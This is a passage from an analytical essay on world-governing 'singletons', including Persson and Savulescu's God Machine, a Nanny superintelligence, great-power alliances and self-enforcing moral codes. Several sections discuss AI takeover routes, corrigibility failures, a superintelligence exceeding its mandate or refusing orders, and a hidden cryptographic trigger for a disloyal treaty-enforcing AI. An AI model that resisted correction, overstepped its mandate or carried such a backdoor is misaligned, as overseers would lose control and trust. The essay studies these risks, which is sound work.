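The philosopher John Harris has been the God Machine's most persistent critic. He argues in *Moral Blindness* (Harris 2016) that morality requires choosing for a reason not to do wrong, and that merely happening to do no evil does not make someone good. The machine would take that choice away where it matters most. He had earlier written that it would stop anyone from learning from moral mistakes, and compared accepting it to selling oneself into slavery.

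In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) reply that people could still learn from lesser wrongs such as petty theft. Most people never decide to commit murder, so the machine would never interfere with their decisions. To show that its mere presence makes no difference, they adapt an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A woman weighs the reasons and decides to do the right thing. A device in her brain would have forced that decision if she had started to choose wrongly, but it never switched on. She decided for the same reasons as someone without the device, so she seems to deserve the same praise.

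They accept that the machine goes further than the law, because people can break a law and risk punishment, whereas the machine makes the crime impossible. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes their 2012 paper as saying that any loss would be outweighed because there would be "no victims suffering from serious crimes".

Harris answers with examples of people who lose an ability without knowing it. If officials secretly cancel a man's passport and he never tries to travel, he has still lost something, because the freedom he took pride in was an illusion. Seriously ill people sometimes save up painkillers so they can end their lives if they need to. If the God Machine swapped the pills for sugar, Harris says, it would harm even those who died without trying to take them.

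These examples show that an unused option can have value, but not that the option to murder has much. The man with the passport loses a freedom he was entitled to, whereas nobody is entitled to kill. Murder also takes away all of the victim's freedom, so a machine that prevented it might leave people freer overall. Pugh (2017) similarly argues in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* that an Aristotelian version of the objection may help critics answer the God Machine argument, but that they would still have to explain why the freedom to do wrong is worth more than people doing right.

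Robert Sparrow (2013), in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, raises an objection that Frankfurt's example doesn't answer. He uses the political philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of freedom as non-domination, under which a person is free when nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. A slave whose kindly master never gives an order is still a slave, because the master could start giving orders tomorrow. The techniques that let the God Machine stop a murderer could also control anybody's motives on any subject. Sparrow concludes that by removing the freedom to do wrong, the machine removes people's freedom altogether.

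"Altogether" seems too strong, since someone who can choose her work, friends and religion is freer than someone who cannot, even if someone else has power over them both. But the objection applies to all four designs, including a gatekeeper that never intrudes on anyone's mind, because each machine must be able to defeat everyone. Citizens of a world democracy also live under a power they cannot resist, but if its constitution works, they can together replace the people who hold it.

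### Who decides what the rules mean

Even the gatekeeper's single rule, against a second superintelligence, needs interpretation. It is unclear whether a million of its slightly subhuman robots would break the rule if they worked together on a physics problem and did better than any human team. The God Machine must decide whether a pilot commits murder when he bombs an arms factory with workers inside, and whether deleting an uploaded mind is killing if an identical copy survives. Its designers cannot list every such case in advance.

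Harris thinks a machine able to settle these questions would have to think for itself, and might reach conclusions that appalled its makers. He imagines a God Machine that persuades itself that the pleasures of sight and sex lead people into temptation, and so engineers all future children to be blind and incapable of sexual pleasure. None of them complains, because they never know what they have missed. The example is deliberately absurd, but it shows that a machine could completely change its constitution in effect while leaving the text intact.

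A human board could decide the difficult cases instead. If the machine always obeyed the board, the board would hold the highest authority and the machine would enforce its decisions. The order would then be a dictatorship by a small group, an alliance or a democracy, depending on who sat on the board and who could replace its members.

Alternatively, the designers could make the rules unchangeable and tell the machine to follow their original meaning. No board could abuse the machine, but nobody could correct the designers' mistakes either. If slave owners had built a God Machine in 1750, it might have treated rebellion as a grave wrong and slavery as permissible. It would have made every slave who resolved to fight forget the idea, and abolitionists might have had very little to support their campaign. Using exact copies of the founding judges, protected by error correction, would have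 made this worse by preserving the owners' opinions perfectly.

Persson and Savulescu try to combine the two approaches. When Harris asked who would review the God Machine, they suggested that a democratically elected assembly could do so regularly. The assembly would rule on borderline acts and might ban a permitted one if it became common. Some acts, such as killing or torturing innocent people without their consent, would be on a permanent blacklist, and others would be on a permanent list of permitted acts. The machine would interfere if members of the assembly were about to remove an act from either list. Persson and Savulescu defend this limit by saying that Germans democratically elected Hitler in 1933. In fact, President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor, and his party never won a majority in a free national election, but their broader point that voters can make terrible choices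 is sound.

Under this plan the assembly can decide only what the founders left open, so it is not the highest authority. A machine that can stop the assembly's members from reclassifying torture can also stop them from deciding anything else, so the assembly would keep its independence only as long as the machine chose to respect it.

Goertzel relies on the Nanny's own judgment. It would avoid any action whose result a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance, and it would be open-minded when "intelligent, thoughtful humans" suggested that it had misinterpreted its goals. But people would never vote on its actions. The Nanny would predict what they would think and decide which critics were thoughtful. Goertzel admits that it might misinterpret the instruction to be open-minded, and then misinterpret its other instructions without being open to correction. He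 says the Nanny should be judged against the alternatives, so his case depends heavily on how dangerous the world would be without one.

A time limit reduces the damage from an early error, provided the machine complies with it. People could also keep the power to make amendments through a slow process, such as a two-thirds vote repeated three times over thirty years. If the machine would obey such a vote, whoever could win it would hold the highest authority, and the machine would govern only between votes. That may be a good arrangement, but it is a democracy that uses a very powerful machine to govern, and its constitution would need to settle who could vote.

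### How the first project could end up in charge

The people who build such a machine will have to answer these questions first, perhaps without intending to govern anyone. Forethought's note on AGI and world government explains how the first AGI project could come to govern by default. The project must choose what rules its AGI will follow. The most obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the last word, including when the rules are unclear or need changing. The board would then control the AGI and any later systems the project builds.

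If progress in AI then became extremely fast, the board might soon have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Forethought's examples of what such a lead could allow include automating more than 99 per cent of the economy, disarming every other military power without bloodshed, and preventing anyone else from building superintelligence. The board would decide whether to return power to others, perhaps by publishing its models or giving them to political leaders.

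The argument assumes that the designers can make AGI follow their instructions, and that the burst of progress would be fast, long and largely independent of outsiders. Forethought says nobody knows whether it would be. Other countries might get access to the models by threatening war, or by withholding components needed to make chips. A private company is the least likely project to end up governing, because its own government could watch it and take it over. If a company did govern, Forethought thinks the chief executive might become a dictator by outwitting the board, colluding with it or ignoring it.

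If Forethought is right, the most likely route to a dominant superintelligence includes a period of human rule. The board would be the singleton once nobody could resist it, and the superintelligence would replace it only by disobeying or because the board permanently gave up its authority. A board might do that if its members distrusted one another more than they distrusted the superintelligence. Goertzel thinks the Nanny could arrive either because one party installed it without asking anybody or because the most powerful governments cooperated more closely than they do today.

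Sparrow questions whether anyone could be trusted with such a project. If people and their institutions are too weak to handle today's technology safely, they have little reason to trust themselves with technology that can control minds, and if their institutions became strong enough to control it, people might no longer need it. This is a good reason for caution but not a proof, because a careful group might design one machine well even though billions of people could not be relied on to behave well forever.

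### Can people oversee a far more capable agent?

Rost examines the most promising case for human oversight, in which a superintelligence has a limited role and aims to fulfil it. Under this "bounded superintelligent authority", as he calls it, the machine works in a specified field, such as checking compliance with treaties. National and local institutions keep every power they have not delegated to it. The constitution lets people constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the machine's role, and requires them to reauthorise it regularly. Formally, this is not a singleton, because people can dismiss the machine, but it becomes one if they cannot do so in practice.

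He tests the arrangement against six criteria: legitimacy, accountability, correction, domination, local self-government and the ability to survive failure. On at least four of them, he finds problems that no version of the arrangement would avoid. These problems arise because existing institutions assume that rulers and the people they govern have broadly similar minds.

A central bank shows how oversight works when experts know more than their supervisors, but not vastly more. Legislators can see whether inflation has met its target, question the bank's officials and appoint new ones. If the officials explain themselves badly, legislators can still check inflation and replace them. With a superintelligence, all three checks might fail together, because legislators might not be able to tell what caused a result, follow the explanation or find a way to punish the machine.

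Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot inspect from reasoning that they cannot understand. Better tools might solve the first problem. A 200-page legal judgment is hard to follow, but a diligent reader can manage it because she thinks much like the judge. If a machine governs well only because it can think in ways that people cannot, any explanation a tool gives them will either be unclear or leave something out. Rost accepts that his verdict on legitimacy would change considerably if better tools turned out to be enough.

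People can trust an expert they don't understand if her record is good, and Rost considers such trust the best route to legitimate rule by a machine. He suggests limiting the machine to fields in which people can judge the results. Preventing disasters is a poor candidate because people can check only some of the results. If the machine reports that it stopped forty secret weapons last year, inspectors can visit the forty laboratories to check whether the weapons were there. But they cannot find the weapons it missed or chose not to report, and a year without attacks might mean that it worked perfectly or that nobody planned one.

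The power to dismiss the machine is even harder to secure. AI researchers call a system "corrigible" if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down, even though it has reasons to resist. Rost considers four ways a superintelligence could be corrigible. It might value accepting correction, but making sure that it did would be part of the alignment problem. Its design might make resistance impossible, but nobody has shown how to do this for such a capable machine. It might be too weak to resist, but then it would not be a dominant superintelligence. Finally, it might conclude for itself that keeping human trust helps it govern well, but then people could dismiss it only while it continued to think so.

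Human rulers have sometimes given up power on time. Rost's example is Cincinnatus, whom the Romans made dictator in a military emergency in 458 BC. The crisis ended within sixteen days, and he resigned. A Roman dictator could serve for at most six months and had to preserve the existing constitution, and he lived among people who could shame or punish him if he stayed longer. The AI Nanny would have a written limit of 200 years, but nobody to enforce it.

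Even a perfectly obedient machine could end up governing nearly everything. Legislatures that saw how well it worked might give it more tasks by ordinary vote. The machine might also exceed its mandate in an emergency and receive approval afterwards because it had succeeded. The boundaries of its field might be unclear, since almost anything can affect almost anything else. If legislatures handed over 2 per cent of their remaining powers each year, they would lose half in about 34 years and 98 per cent in 200, without anyone breaking the law. Rost suggests clear limits that an independent body could enforce.

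Rost responds to the complaint that he judged the machine by standards it was bound to fail, since democratic theory requires governments to give reasons that citizens can understand. He replies that the same tests gave mixed results for central banks, courts and other existing institutions. This is a fair reply for most of his tests, but not for the test for domination, which any singleton will fail because it is by definition something nobody can displace. Rost also accepts that several superintelligent machines with different goals might check one another. The highest authority would then belong to whatever arrangement settled their disagreements.

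### Scope, monitoring and reserve power

A dominant superintelligence stays minimalist only as long as it chooses to keep to its mandate, because nobody can force it to. If a gatekeeper decided to run the economy as well, people could object but not stop it.

The God Machine probably has the narrowest scope of the four. It forbids a few acts that most people never consider, and leaves taxes, trade and research alone. The gatekeeper's only rule closes off a whole field of science. The Nanny would manage much of medicine and the economy, and the Sysop could regulate anything.

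The God Machine needs the most monitoring, because it reads every thought of every person. Persson and Savulescu point out that billions of people are comfortable with a God who does the same. But most believers think God is perfectly good, and nobody could be as sure about a machine. A gatekeeper might need to watch only chip factories and large computing centres, as long as nobody could build a superintelligence without them. If better software made it possible to build one on a home computer, the gatekeeper would have to inspect every home computer or control what programs people could write.

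All four machines need enough reserve power to defeat any opponent, and the amount depends on what they let people invent. The gatekeeper stops technological progress, so its opponents never grow much stronger and it can stay as it is. A machine that let progress continue would have to keep improving itself to stay ahead, and its goals could drift with each improvement. Goertzel tries to avoid this by forbidding the Nanny to change its own intelligence quickly, but human scientists might then catch up before its 200 years were over. To keep its lead, the Nanny would have to restrict their research more and more, including some of the research they needed to prepare for its departure.

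## A stable alliance of powers

An alliance leaves several governments at the top, each with its own territory and laws and probably its own army. It is a singleton only if they decide jointly on the questions that matter and can enforce their decisions on any member that objects. Bostrom accepts any decision procedure that solves the singleton's internal coordination problems, and it need not otherwise be a monolith. He is stricter about enforcement, since the alliance he imagines could impose basic laws on its members. If the strongest member can leave and rearm whenever it likes, the world still has more than one independent power at the highest level, even while the members cooperate.

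The boundary between a close alliance and a world government is blurred. Assadi's example is the United States under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789. The sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a body that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate force, so that everyone else may use force only as far as it permits. Assadi is unsure whether the thirteen American states were one state or many by that definition. They would not have been a singleton even if no one else had lived on the planet, because their Congress could ask them for money and soldiers but could not make them provide either.

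### Two alliances that could not control their members

After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia agreed to meet regularly to preserve the peace settlement, and France joined them in 1818. Historians call this arrangement the Concert of Europe. It had no voting rule and no common army, so it could act only through willing members.

That was often enough against small states. Austrian troops put down a revolution in Naples in 1821 with the support of Russia and Prussia. When the Dutch king refused to hand over the citadel of Antwerp to newly independent Belgium, a French army captured it in 1832 while British and French ships blockaded the Dutch coast. In 1840 the other four powers even made France back down. France supported Muhammad Ali, the ruler of Egypt, who had taken Syria from the Ottoman Empire, and the French government threatened war when the four powers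 agreed to force him out of Syria.

That worked because four members agreed and the fifth did not want to fight alone. In 1853 Russia occupied two Ottoman principalities on the Danube and would not accept the other powers' terms. Britain and France fought Russia in the war that followed, while Austria and Prussia stayed out, and hundreds of thousands of people died. The great powers had kept the peace among themselves for almost forty years, but they had no way to make a determined member obey except an ordinary war.

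The United Nations Security Council has the binding written procedure that the Concert lacked. In November 1990 it authorised states to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and an American-led coalition did so within three months. The soldiers belonged to the coalition, because no state has ever made an agreement to supply the Council with troops.

The UN Security Council can do almost nothing against a permanent member. In February 2022 eleven of its fifteen members voted for a resolution condemning Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Russia vetoed it. In 1956 Britain and France vetoed a call for Israel to withdraw from Egypt, and then attacked Egypt themselves. They stopped after a week, largely because the United States, a stronger member, put pressure on them outside the Council's rules by refusing to support the falling pound.

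The veto probably helps keep the great powers in the organisation, because it assures each of them that the Council will never order a war against it. An alliance that was a singleton would need the opposite rule, under which a member accused of breaking the constitution had no vote on the response. A government would accept that rule only if it trusted the others not to use it against it unfairly.

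### Why allies fight

War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so it is puzzling that governments that foresee the damage don't settle beforehand. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) sets out this puzzle and looks for answers that don't depend on anyone being foolish. Suppose two allies dispute territory worth 100 units. Both know that the stronger would win a war 60 per cent of the time and that fighting would do 10 units of damage to each. The stronger can expect 50 units from a war and the weaker 30, so any division that gives the stronger between 50 and 70 units is better for both than war.

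Fearon argues that the lack of a world authority, which people often blame for war, explains why states *can* fight but not why they fail to find a bargain that both would prefer. An alliance therefore needs some way for its members to find good bargains and keep them, but it does not need a ruler to create those bargains.

Private information can stop rival powers from finding a peaceful settlement. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance. Their estimates of their own chances added up to well over 100 per cent, and Russia saw no need to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could not explain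 its plan of attack without spoiling it.

Assadi suggests that cryptography might one day let a government prove a single fact while revealing nothing else. Today, the United States would find it hard to prove that its nuclear weapons could survive a surprise attack without helping an enemy destroy them. Reliable lie detectors might also let leaders show how determined they are. He warns against confidence in either possibility, because future technology may instead help people deceive each other.

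Even perfectly informed allies can fight if they cannot bind themselves to an agreement. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. People who deal with each other regularly often keep their word because a cheat can expect punishment next time. The gunslingers cannot rely on this, because a dead man cannot punish the one who shot him.

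States face the same problem if striking first brings a large enough advantage. In the dispute over 100 units, suppose that whoever attacks first wins 75 per cent of the time. Each side can then expect 65 units from a surprise attack, after the costs of war, so each needs at least 65 to accept peace, and no division of 100 gives both that much. In general, no peaceful division enforces itself if attacking first, rather than being attacked, raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as fractions of the prize.

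Fearon doubts that this has often caused wars by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views on the benefits of attacking first, they did not conclude that one side was bound to attack regardless of any agreement. He thinks a first-strike advantage more plausibly narrows the range of acceptable bargains, which makes other disagreements more dangerous.

A slower version of the problem arises when one member is gaining power. It may promise to be generous later if the others leave it alone while it is weak, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong. The declining members may therefore prefer to fight now. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Even a fair division can start this process. In Assadi's example, two countries agree that one has a 60 per cent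 chance of winning a war and consider splitting the disputed resources in that proportion. The favoured country might then use its new resources to demand the rest.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks share a mechanism, in which power can shift so far and so quickly that no credible bargain can compensate for it. An alliance's long-term stability therefore depends on how suddenly a member could pull ahead. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to states as one of them approaches superintelligence, and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

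### When loyalty pays

A simple model with illustrative figures shows how large a lead an alliance can tolerate. Each member receives 3 units a year while the alliance holds. A member that defects wins with probability *q*, and then rules for good and receives 10 units a year. If it fails, it receives 1 unit a year for good. Let *d* again be the value of a unit next year compared with a unit now. Loyalty is then worth

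3 × (1 + *d* + *d*² + …),

and defection is worth

(10*q* + 1 − *q*) × (1 + *d* + *d*² + …).

The sum in *d* appears in both expressions, so it cancels. Loyalty is worthwhile only if 3 is at least 1 + 9*q*, which means *q* can be at most 2/9, or about 22 per cent.

Patience makes no difference because every outcome is permanent. In Weingast's model of citizens and their ruler, patient groups resisted because they expected to face the same ruler again. Here, patience increases in equal proportion how much a member cares about losing its place in the alliance and how much it cares about ruling the world.

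| | Loyal member | Failed defector | Successful defector | Loyalty pays if *q* is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 3 | 1 | 10 | 22% |
| Harsher penalty | 3 | 0 | 10 | 30% |
| More generous alliance | 5 | 1 | 10 | 44% |
| Larger prize | 3 | 1 | 100 | 2% |

A harsher penalty helps only a little in this example, because a successful defector never suffers it. The same problem limits another remedy that Assadi discusses. Jon Hovi and his collaborators proposed that countries joining an environmental treaty should deposit large sums in escrow, which they would forfeit if they broke the treaty, and Assadi suggests extending the idea to peace treaties. A deposit may deter a country from cheating on its emissions, but it would do less to deter a country that expects to conquer the world, because that country can expect to get its deposit back.

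The limit also depends on what leaders want. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a leader's satisfaction, the limit rises from 22 to 48 per cent. If the alliance then becomes so productive that loyal members get 30 units and a conqueror would get 100, while a failed defector still gets 1, the limit rises to 74 per cent. Assadi cites Ben Garfinkel's similar argument that wealthy people have less to gain from robbing their neighbours because they are already satisfied. But he notes that this depends on modern human psychology, which may change. Wealth might never satisfy a leader who wants to convert the whole world to a religion.

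Suspicion lowers the chance of winning that a member needs before it will defect. If a member thinks there is an even chance that someone else is about to take over and leave it with 1 unit a year, loyalty is worth only 2 units a year on average. It will then defect if its own chance of winning is above 11 per cent. A false rumour could therefore break up an alliance whose members all intended to stay. Conspiracies are somewhat harder to start. Two members who shared the prize equally would get 5 units each, so they would need a better than even chance of winning. Each would also have to rule beside a partner who had already betrayed an alliance.

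The alliance therefore has to know roughly what each member's chance of a successful defection is and keep it below the limit. If a member starts at 10 per cent and a secret weapons programme adds 4 points a year, the others have about three years to detect the programme and respond. If inspectors can estimate the chance only to within 10 points, the alliance must act whenever an estimate exceeds 12 per cent. If a scientific discovery could take a member from 10 to 50 per cent within a month, inspectors would have to be in the laboratory before anyone made it.

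### Promises that nobody can break

Bostrom suggests that advanced minds might commit themselves permanently to an alliance and prove that they had done so. Mind-scanning could show what they wanted, and technology for controlling motivation could ensure that they kept wanting it. A member committed in this way would stay loyal even if it were certain to defeat the others, so the alliance would no longer have to keep its members evenly matched.

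Bostrom is writing about individual minds, and it is harder to bind a government to a commitment. The commitment would have to cover the president, everyone who might succeed her, and every officer who could overthrow her. The other side would have to verify that the scan detected real motives rather than rehearsed ones, that no commander had avoided the scan, and that nobody could reverse the procedure later. If minds were digital, the other side would also have to look for hidden copies.

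Timing also matters, because a side that makes itself incapable of attacking an hour before the other does is at the other's mercy for that hour. Computer programs might solve this by checking one another's commitments and then activating them all at once. People who bind themselves through brain surgery could hardly do the same, but they could disarm in small steps while the procedures were under way.

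Some writers expect advanced AI systems to find all this easy, because they could show each other their code and modify themselves to keep promises. Assadi cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents could probably behave as a single agent. If so, an alliance of such machines might be a singleton almost from the moment it formed. Assadi finds the evidence unconvincing. If the machines are vastly larger versions of today's neural networks, they may be little better at reading and rewriting themselves than people are with their own brains.

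A permanent commitment would also remain in force if the alliance's character changed. Members who had promised to obey its leaders would still obey them if the leaders became tyrants. A promise to uphold the constitution, including its rules for amendment, would be safer, but somebody would then have to decide when the leaders had broken it.

### An enforcer built by rivals

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that rivals with different values could agree on a compromise, jointly design AI systems that embody it, and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. This remedy would not require anyone to alter human minds. Assadi discusses a similar proposal by Bostrom and Shulman for "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement without further orders. Neither side would have to trust the other's next president, because no president would control the machines.

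But each side's engineers could cheat while building them. Assadi uses the Underhanded C Contest as a warning. It invites programmers to write malicious code that looks harmless to expert readers. The 2015 problem, set with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, was about two countries that inspect each other's warheads to verify disarmament. Their program compared each object to a trusted one and answered only "yes" or "no", to keep the measurements secret. The winning entry changed the number of bytes the program analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could then get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

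The trick might not have worked in a programming language that allows mathematical proofs about what a program does. Lennart Heim, whom Assadi cites on this point, adds that two parties can still deceive each other about how to interpret a program they have written together. An AI system would be much harder to check than a short program. The factors of a huge number would be an ideal signal to trigger a disloyal machine, because testers could not work out the factors and so could not stage the signal. An engineer who had chosen the factors herself could send them on the day her government wanted to take over.

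Before giving up any weapons, each side therefore needs strong evidence that the machine has the agreed goals and no hidden loyalty. Each side could test its own copy with its own tools, using the loyalty tests that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recommend, so that it doesn't have to rely on the other's report. It would also have to check that the robots ran the version it had tested and that nobody could replace the software afterwards.

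Hidden forces are another danger. Suppose two countries each have 100 units of military strength and give half to the enforcer. The enforcer then has 100 units and each country has 50, so it can defeat a country that breaks the treaty. But if one country had secretly kept another 60 units, it would have 110, and the enforcer might lose. The countries could start with small transfers and increase them as inspectors became more confident, but at every stage the enforcer must be strong enough to respond to whatever cheating is still possible.

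With 100 units, the enforcer is about as strong as the two countries combined. If each had given it 60, it would have 120 units to their combined 80, and they could no longer expect to overpower it. Their alliance would remain the highest authority only if the enforcer obeyed their joint orders. If it refused a joint order to stop or to accept an amendment, the machine would be the singleton, with the treaty as its constitution.

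An enforcement machine that accepts joint amendments lets the countries correct their mistakes, but one government might install a puppet government in the other country and then sign for both. The machine could guard against this by waiting ten years before carrying out an amendment, with an election in each country during that time.

Governments might pay for such an enforcer even if they cared little about the distant future. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that machines that think much faster than people could speed up invention, power shifts and wars. Human leaders might then see as much turmoil in a year as their predecessors saw in a lifetime. Leaders who wanted only to stay alive and in office would have reason to support central enforcement of international agreements. Once they had paid to set it up, making it last much longer might cost little more.

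### A convention before anyone has won

Rivals probably have the best chance of agreeing on binding rules before any of them has a decisive lead. A January 2026 proposal in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* calls for an international convention at about that stage. Once AI crossed certain capability thresholds, the United States would stop developing its most advanced systems for one month and invite other countries to help draft treaties to govern an intelligence explosion.

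A panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, would decide when the month should begin. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused their own work and did not steal American models, though the United States would probably still have the final say. The treaties might cover new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital minds, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police.

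The timing fits the model of defection. During the month, other countries could still retaliate against a leader that tried to take everything, which would limit its chance of success. After the month ended, that chance might rise quickly. If the United States gained an overwhelming lead, its earlier promises would be as hard to believe as those of any other rising power. One possible safeguard is to require that all further development take place in an international project, so that no country gets the lead alone. Forethought says it is unclear whether enforcement would work in practice. Delegates could hardly create the inspectors and forces to uphold an alliance's constitution within a month, even though they could write the constitution in that time.

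The United States and China are still very far from binding enforcement. In September 2026 they agreed only to a channel for AI incidents and further talks, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

### How little an alliance could regulate

An alliance can have a narrow scope, because each member makes its own laws and polices its own citizens. The common rules could cover little more than weapons, rival alliances and departures into space. But the alliance also has to stop its members from becoming too unequal, and that could involve it in their ordinary affairs.

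Suppose an alliance has five equal members, and each one's chance of defeating the others matches its share of their total strength. Each starts at 20 per cent, just under the model's limit. If one member grows 1 percentage point a year faster than the rest, its share passes 22 per cent in about thirteen years, without it breaking a rule or hiding anything. The alliance could tax that growth, but few great powers would accept a penalty for good economic management. A cap on armies and dangerous research would interfere less, and it would be enough as long as a rich country needed several years to turn its wealth into weapons and the others could see it doing so.

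The alliance could aim most of its monitoring at governments and large laboratories. Even then, it might have to monitor fairly small installations, as a proposal by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggests. Their ban on superintelligence would depend on a coalition led by the United States and China, and would centre on verification because the parties do not trust each other. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft treaty requires monitoring of any AI training that uses more than 10²² arithmetic operations, and prohibits training above 10²⁴. It covers groups of chips with the capacity of 16 Nvidia H100s. One H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so inspectors would have to keep track of installations only as powerful as 50 to 160 home computers.

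The reserve power can stay in national armies, as in Wendt's federation, if the other members will reliably act together against a defector. With five equal members, a defector is outnumbered four to one if all the others fight, but only two to one if two of them stay out, as Austria and Prussia did in the Crimean War.

An alliance of leading powers would also rule over countries that never joined it and had no vote, because it would have to prevent them from building decisive weapons. The treaty that MIRI describes is less strict. Its signatories would only have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban on other countries. A singleton could not leave enforcement to volunteers, because a single outsider with a decisive weapon might defeat the whole alliance.

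In the model, members have a selfish reason to treat outsiders well. A country that receives only 1 unit a year is already as badly off as a failed defector, so it has nothing to lose by rebelling, however small its chance of winning. If it receives 2 units, rebelling is worthwhile only if its chance of winning is above 11 per cent. The alliance could therefore make itself somewhat more secure by offering outsiders trade or aid.

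Outsiders would have as much reason to doubt the alliance's promises as they would to doubt those of a democratic coalition that could defeat everyone else. In 1815 Austria, Prussia and Russia made the Polish city of Kraków a free republic under their joint protection. After an uprising in 1846, the three protectors agreed that Austria should annex it. Britain and France protested but did nothing more, and Kraków remained Austrian until 1918.

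## A moral code that enforces itself

A moral code might do without the governments that make an alliance's decisions and the armies that carry them out, since nobody would hold office under it.

A self-enforcing moral code would rely on the incentive Bostrom describes, created when followers favour one another over outsiders. Once enough people have accepted the code, an outsider has a selfish reason to join even if he cares nothing for the rules. Each convert makes joining more attractive to the next person, and eventually everyone may join.

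### When joining pays

A simple model with illustrative figures shows how many people are enough. Suppose that people meet at random, and that each follower gives a benefit *b* to anyone he takes for a fellow follower. Keeping the code costs *c*, which includes the cost of helping others. Followers detect a non-follower with probability *d* and wrongly exclude a genuine follower with probability *e*. If a share *p* of the population follows the code, a follower can expect

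*pb*(1 − *e*) − *c*.

A non-follower pays nothing and still collects the benefit whenever followers fail to detect him, so he can expect

*pb*(1 − *d*).

Joining is worthwhile if a follower can expect to do better than a non-follower, which requires *p* > *c*/(*b*(*d* − *e*)). The table shows this threshold for *b* = 10 and *c* = 2.

| Chance of detecting a non-follower | Chance of wrongly excluding a follower | Joining pays once the share of followers exceeds |
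|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 67% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | Joining never pays |

Detection helps only if it is accurate. In the second row, suspicious followers catch more cheats than in the first, but they also turn away three times as many honest people, and the threshold rises.

The first followers lose by joining, because they give up 2 units and hardly ever meet anyone who rewards them. A code could get past this stage if its followers dealt mainly with one another. A sect of a thousand people is a negligible share of humanity, but if its members do half their business among themselves, they are already above the 29 per cent threshold. Outsiders nearby who could expect to join in that business would then have a reason to convert.

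A code that everyone follows can also collapse. In the first row, when the whole world follows the code, each follower receives 7 units and anyone who quietly stops receives 2. If a new way of faking compliance cuts the chance of detection to 0.25, anyone who stops receives 7.5, so every follower has a reason to stop at once. A worldwide code therefore depends on detection staying good through every later change in technology.

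Even with good detection, the most anyone can lose by abandoning the code is 5 units. This may be enough to stop petty theft, but it would not stop someone who expected to gain 1,000 units by using a secret weapon. To be a singleton, the code has to prevent such a person from succeeding, so its followers must be willing to attack or imprison him as well as refuse to trade with him. Using force is dangerous and expensive, and each follower would prefer somebody else to do it.

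### Punishing people who do not punish

In 1986 the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied this problem with two computer simulations. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both and ran them for much longer.

The first simulation has twenty agents, each of which gets chances to cheat. Cheating earns an agent 3 points and takes 1 point from each of the others. The chance of being seen by any given agent varies from one occasion to the next, and an agent can take this into account when deciding whether to cheat. A witness can take 9 points from the cheat but loses 2 by doing so. Each agent has a level of boldness, which is how much risk of being seen it will accept, and a level of vengefulness, which is the chance that it will punish a cheat it has seen. After every agent has had four chances to cheat, the highest scorers leave two copies of themselves and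 the lowest leave none, with occasional random changes.

Axelrod ran this simulation five times, for 100 generations each, and got three different outcomes. He concluded, correctly according to Galan and Izquierdo, that the norm against cheating would usually collapse. Punishment discourages cheats, which helps everyone, but the witness alone bears the burden of punishing. Agents that behave well and never punish therefore do better than agents that punish, until too few punishers remain to deter cheating.

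He then added a "metanorm". An agent that sees a witness ignore a cheat can punish the witness, who again loses 9 points while the punisher loses 2. The norm held in all five runs.

Galan and Izquierdo repeated the second simulation 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm was almost always in place, as Axelrod had found, but over the long run it usually collapsed. When nearly everyone obeys, the few agents that still cheat do so when hardly anyone can see them. A witness who doesn't punish them is also very unlikely to be seen, so forgiving agents gain an advantage. In periods when nobody cheats, vengefulness can fall by chance without lowering anyone's score. When cheating returns, few agents are willing to punish it.

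The result also depends on how harshly the agents treat witnesses who do nothing. In one round an agent could gain 3 points by cheating but lose as many as 3,078 by failing to punish. The norm collapsed quickly when Galan and Izquierdo cut the penalty for silent witnesses, and the points agents lose by imposing it, to a tenth of their original values. They think the lower values are more realistic, since people may grumble at someone who is late for a meeting but seldom at colleagues who fail to complain about it.

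The norm lasted better when cheating was more tempting. When the reward for cheating was 10 points instead of 3, the norm held in almost every run, because frequent violations kept exposing the agents that failed to punish. A moral code that everyone obeyed for centuries might therefore be weaker than it looked, as its followers would have had no practice enforcing it. They might need regular drills in which volunteers broke a rule to see who responded. The simulation cannot show how long a real code would last, because its generations do not correspond to a fixed number of years.

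A metanorm leads to a further problem, since somebody must also punish those who fail to punish silent witnesses, and so on without end. Axelrod avoided this by using a single trait for both kinds of punishment, so that an agent willing to punish cheats was equally willing to punish silent witnesses. Galan and Izquierdo think the norm would probably not last without this link.

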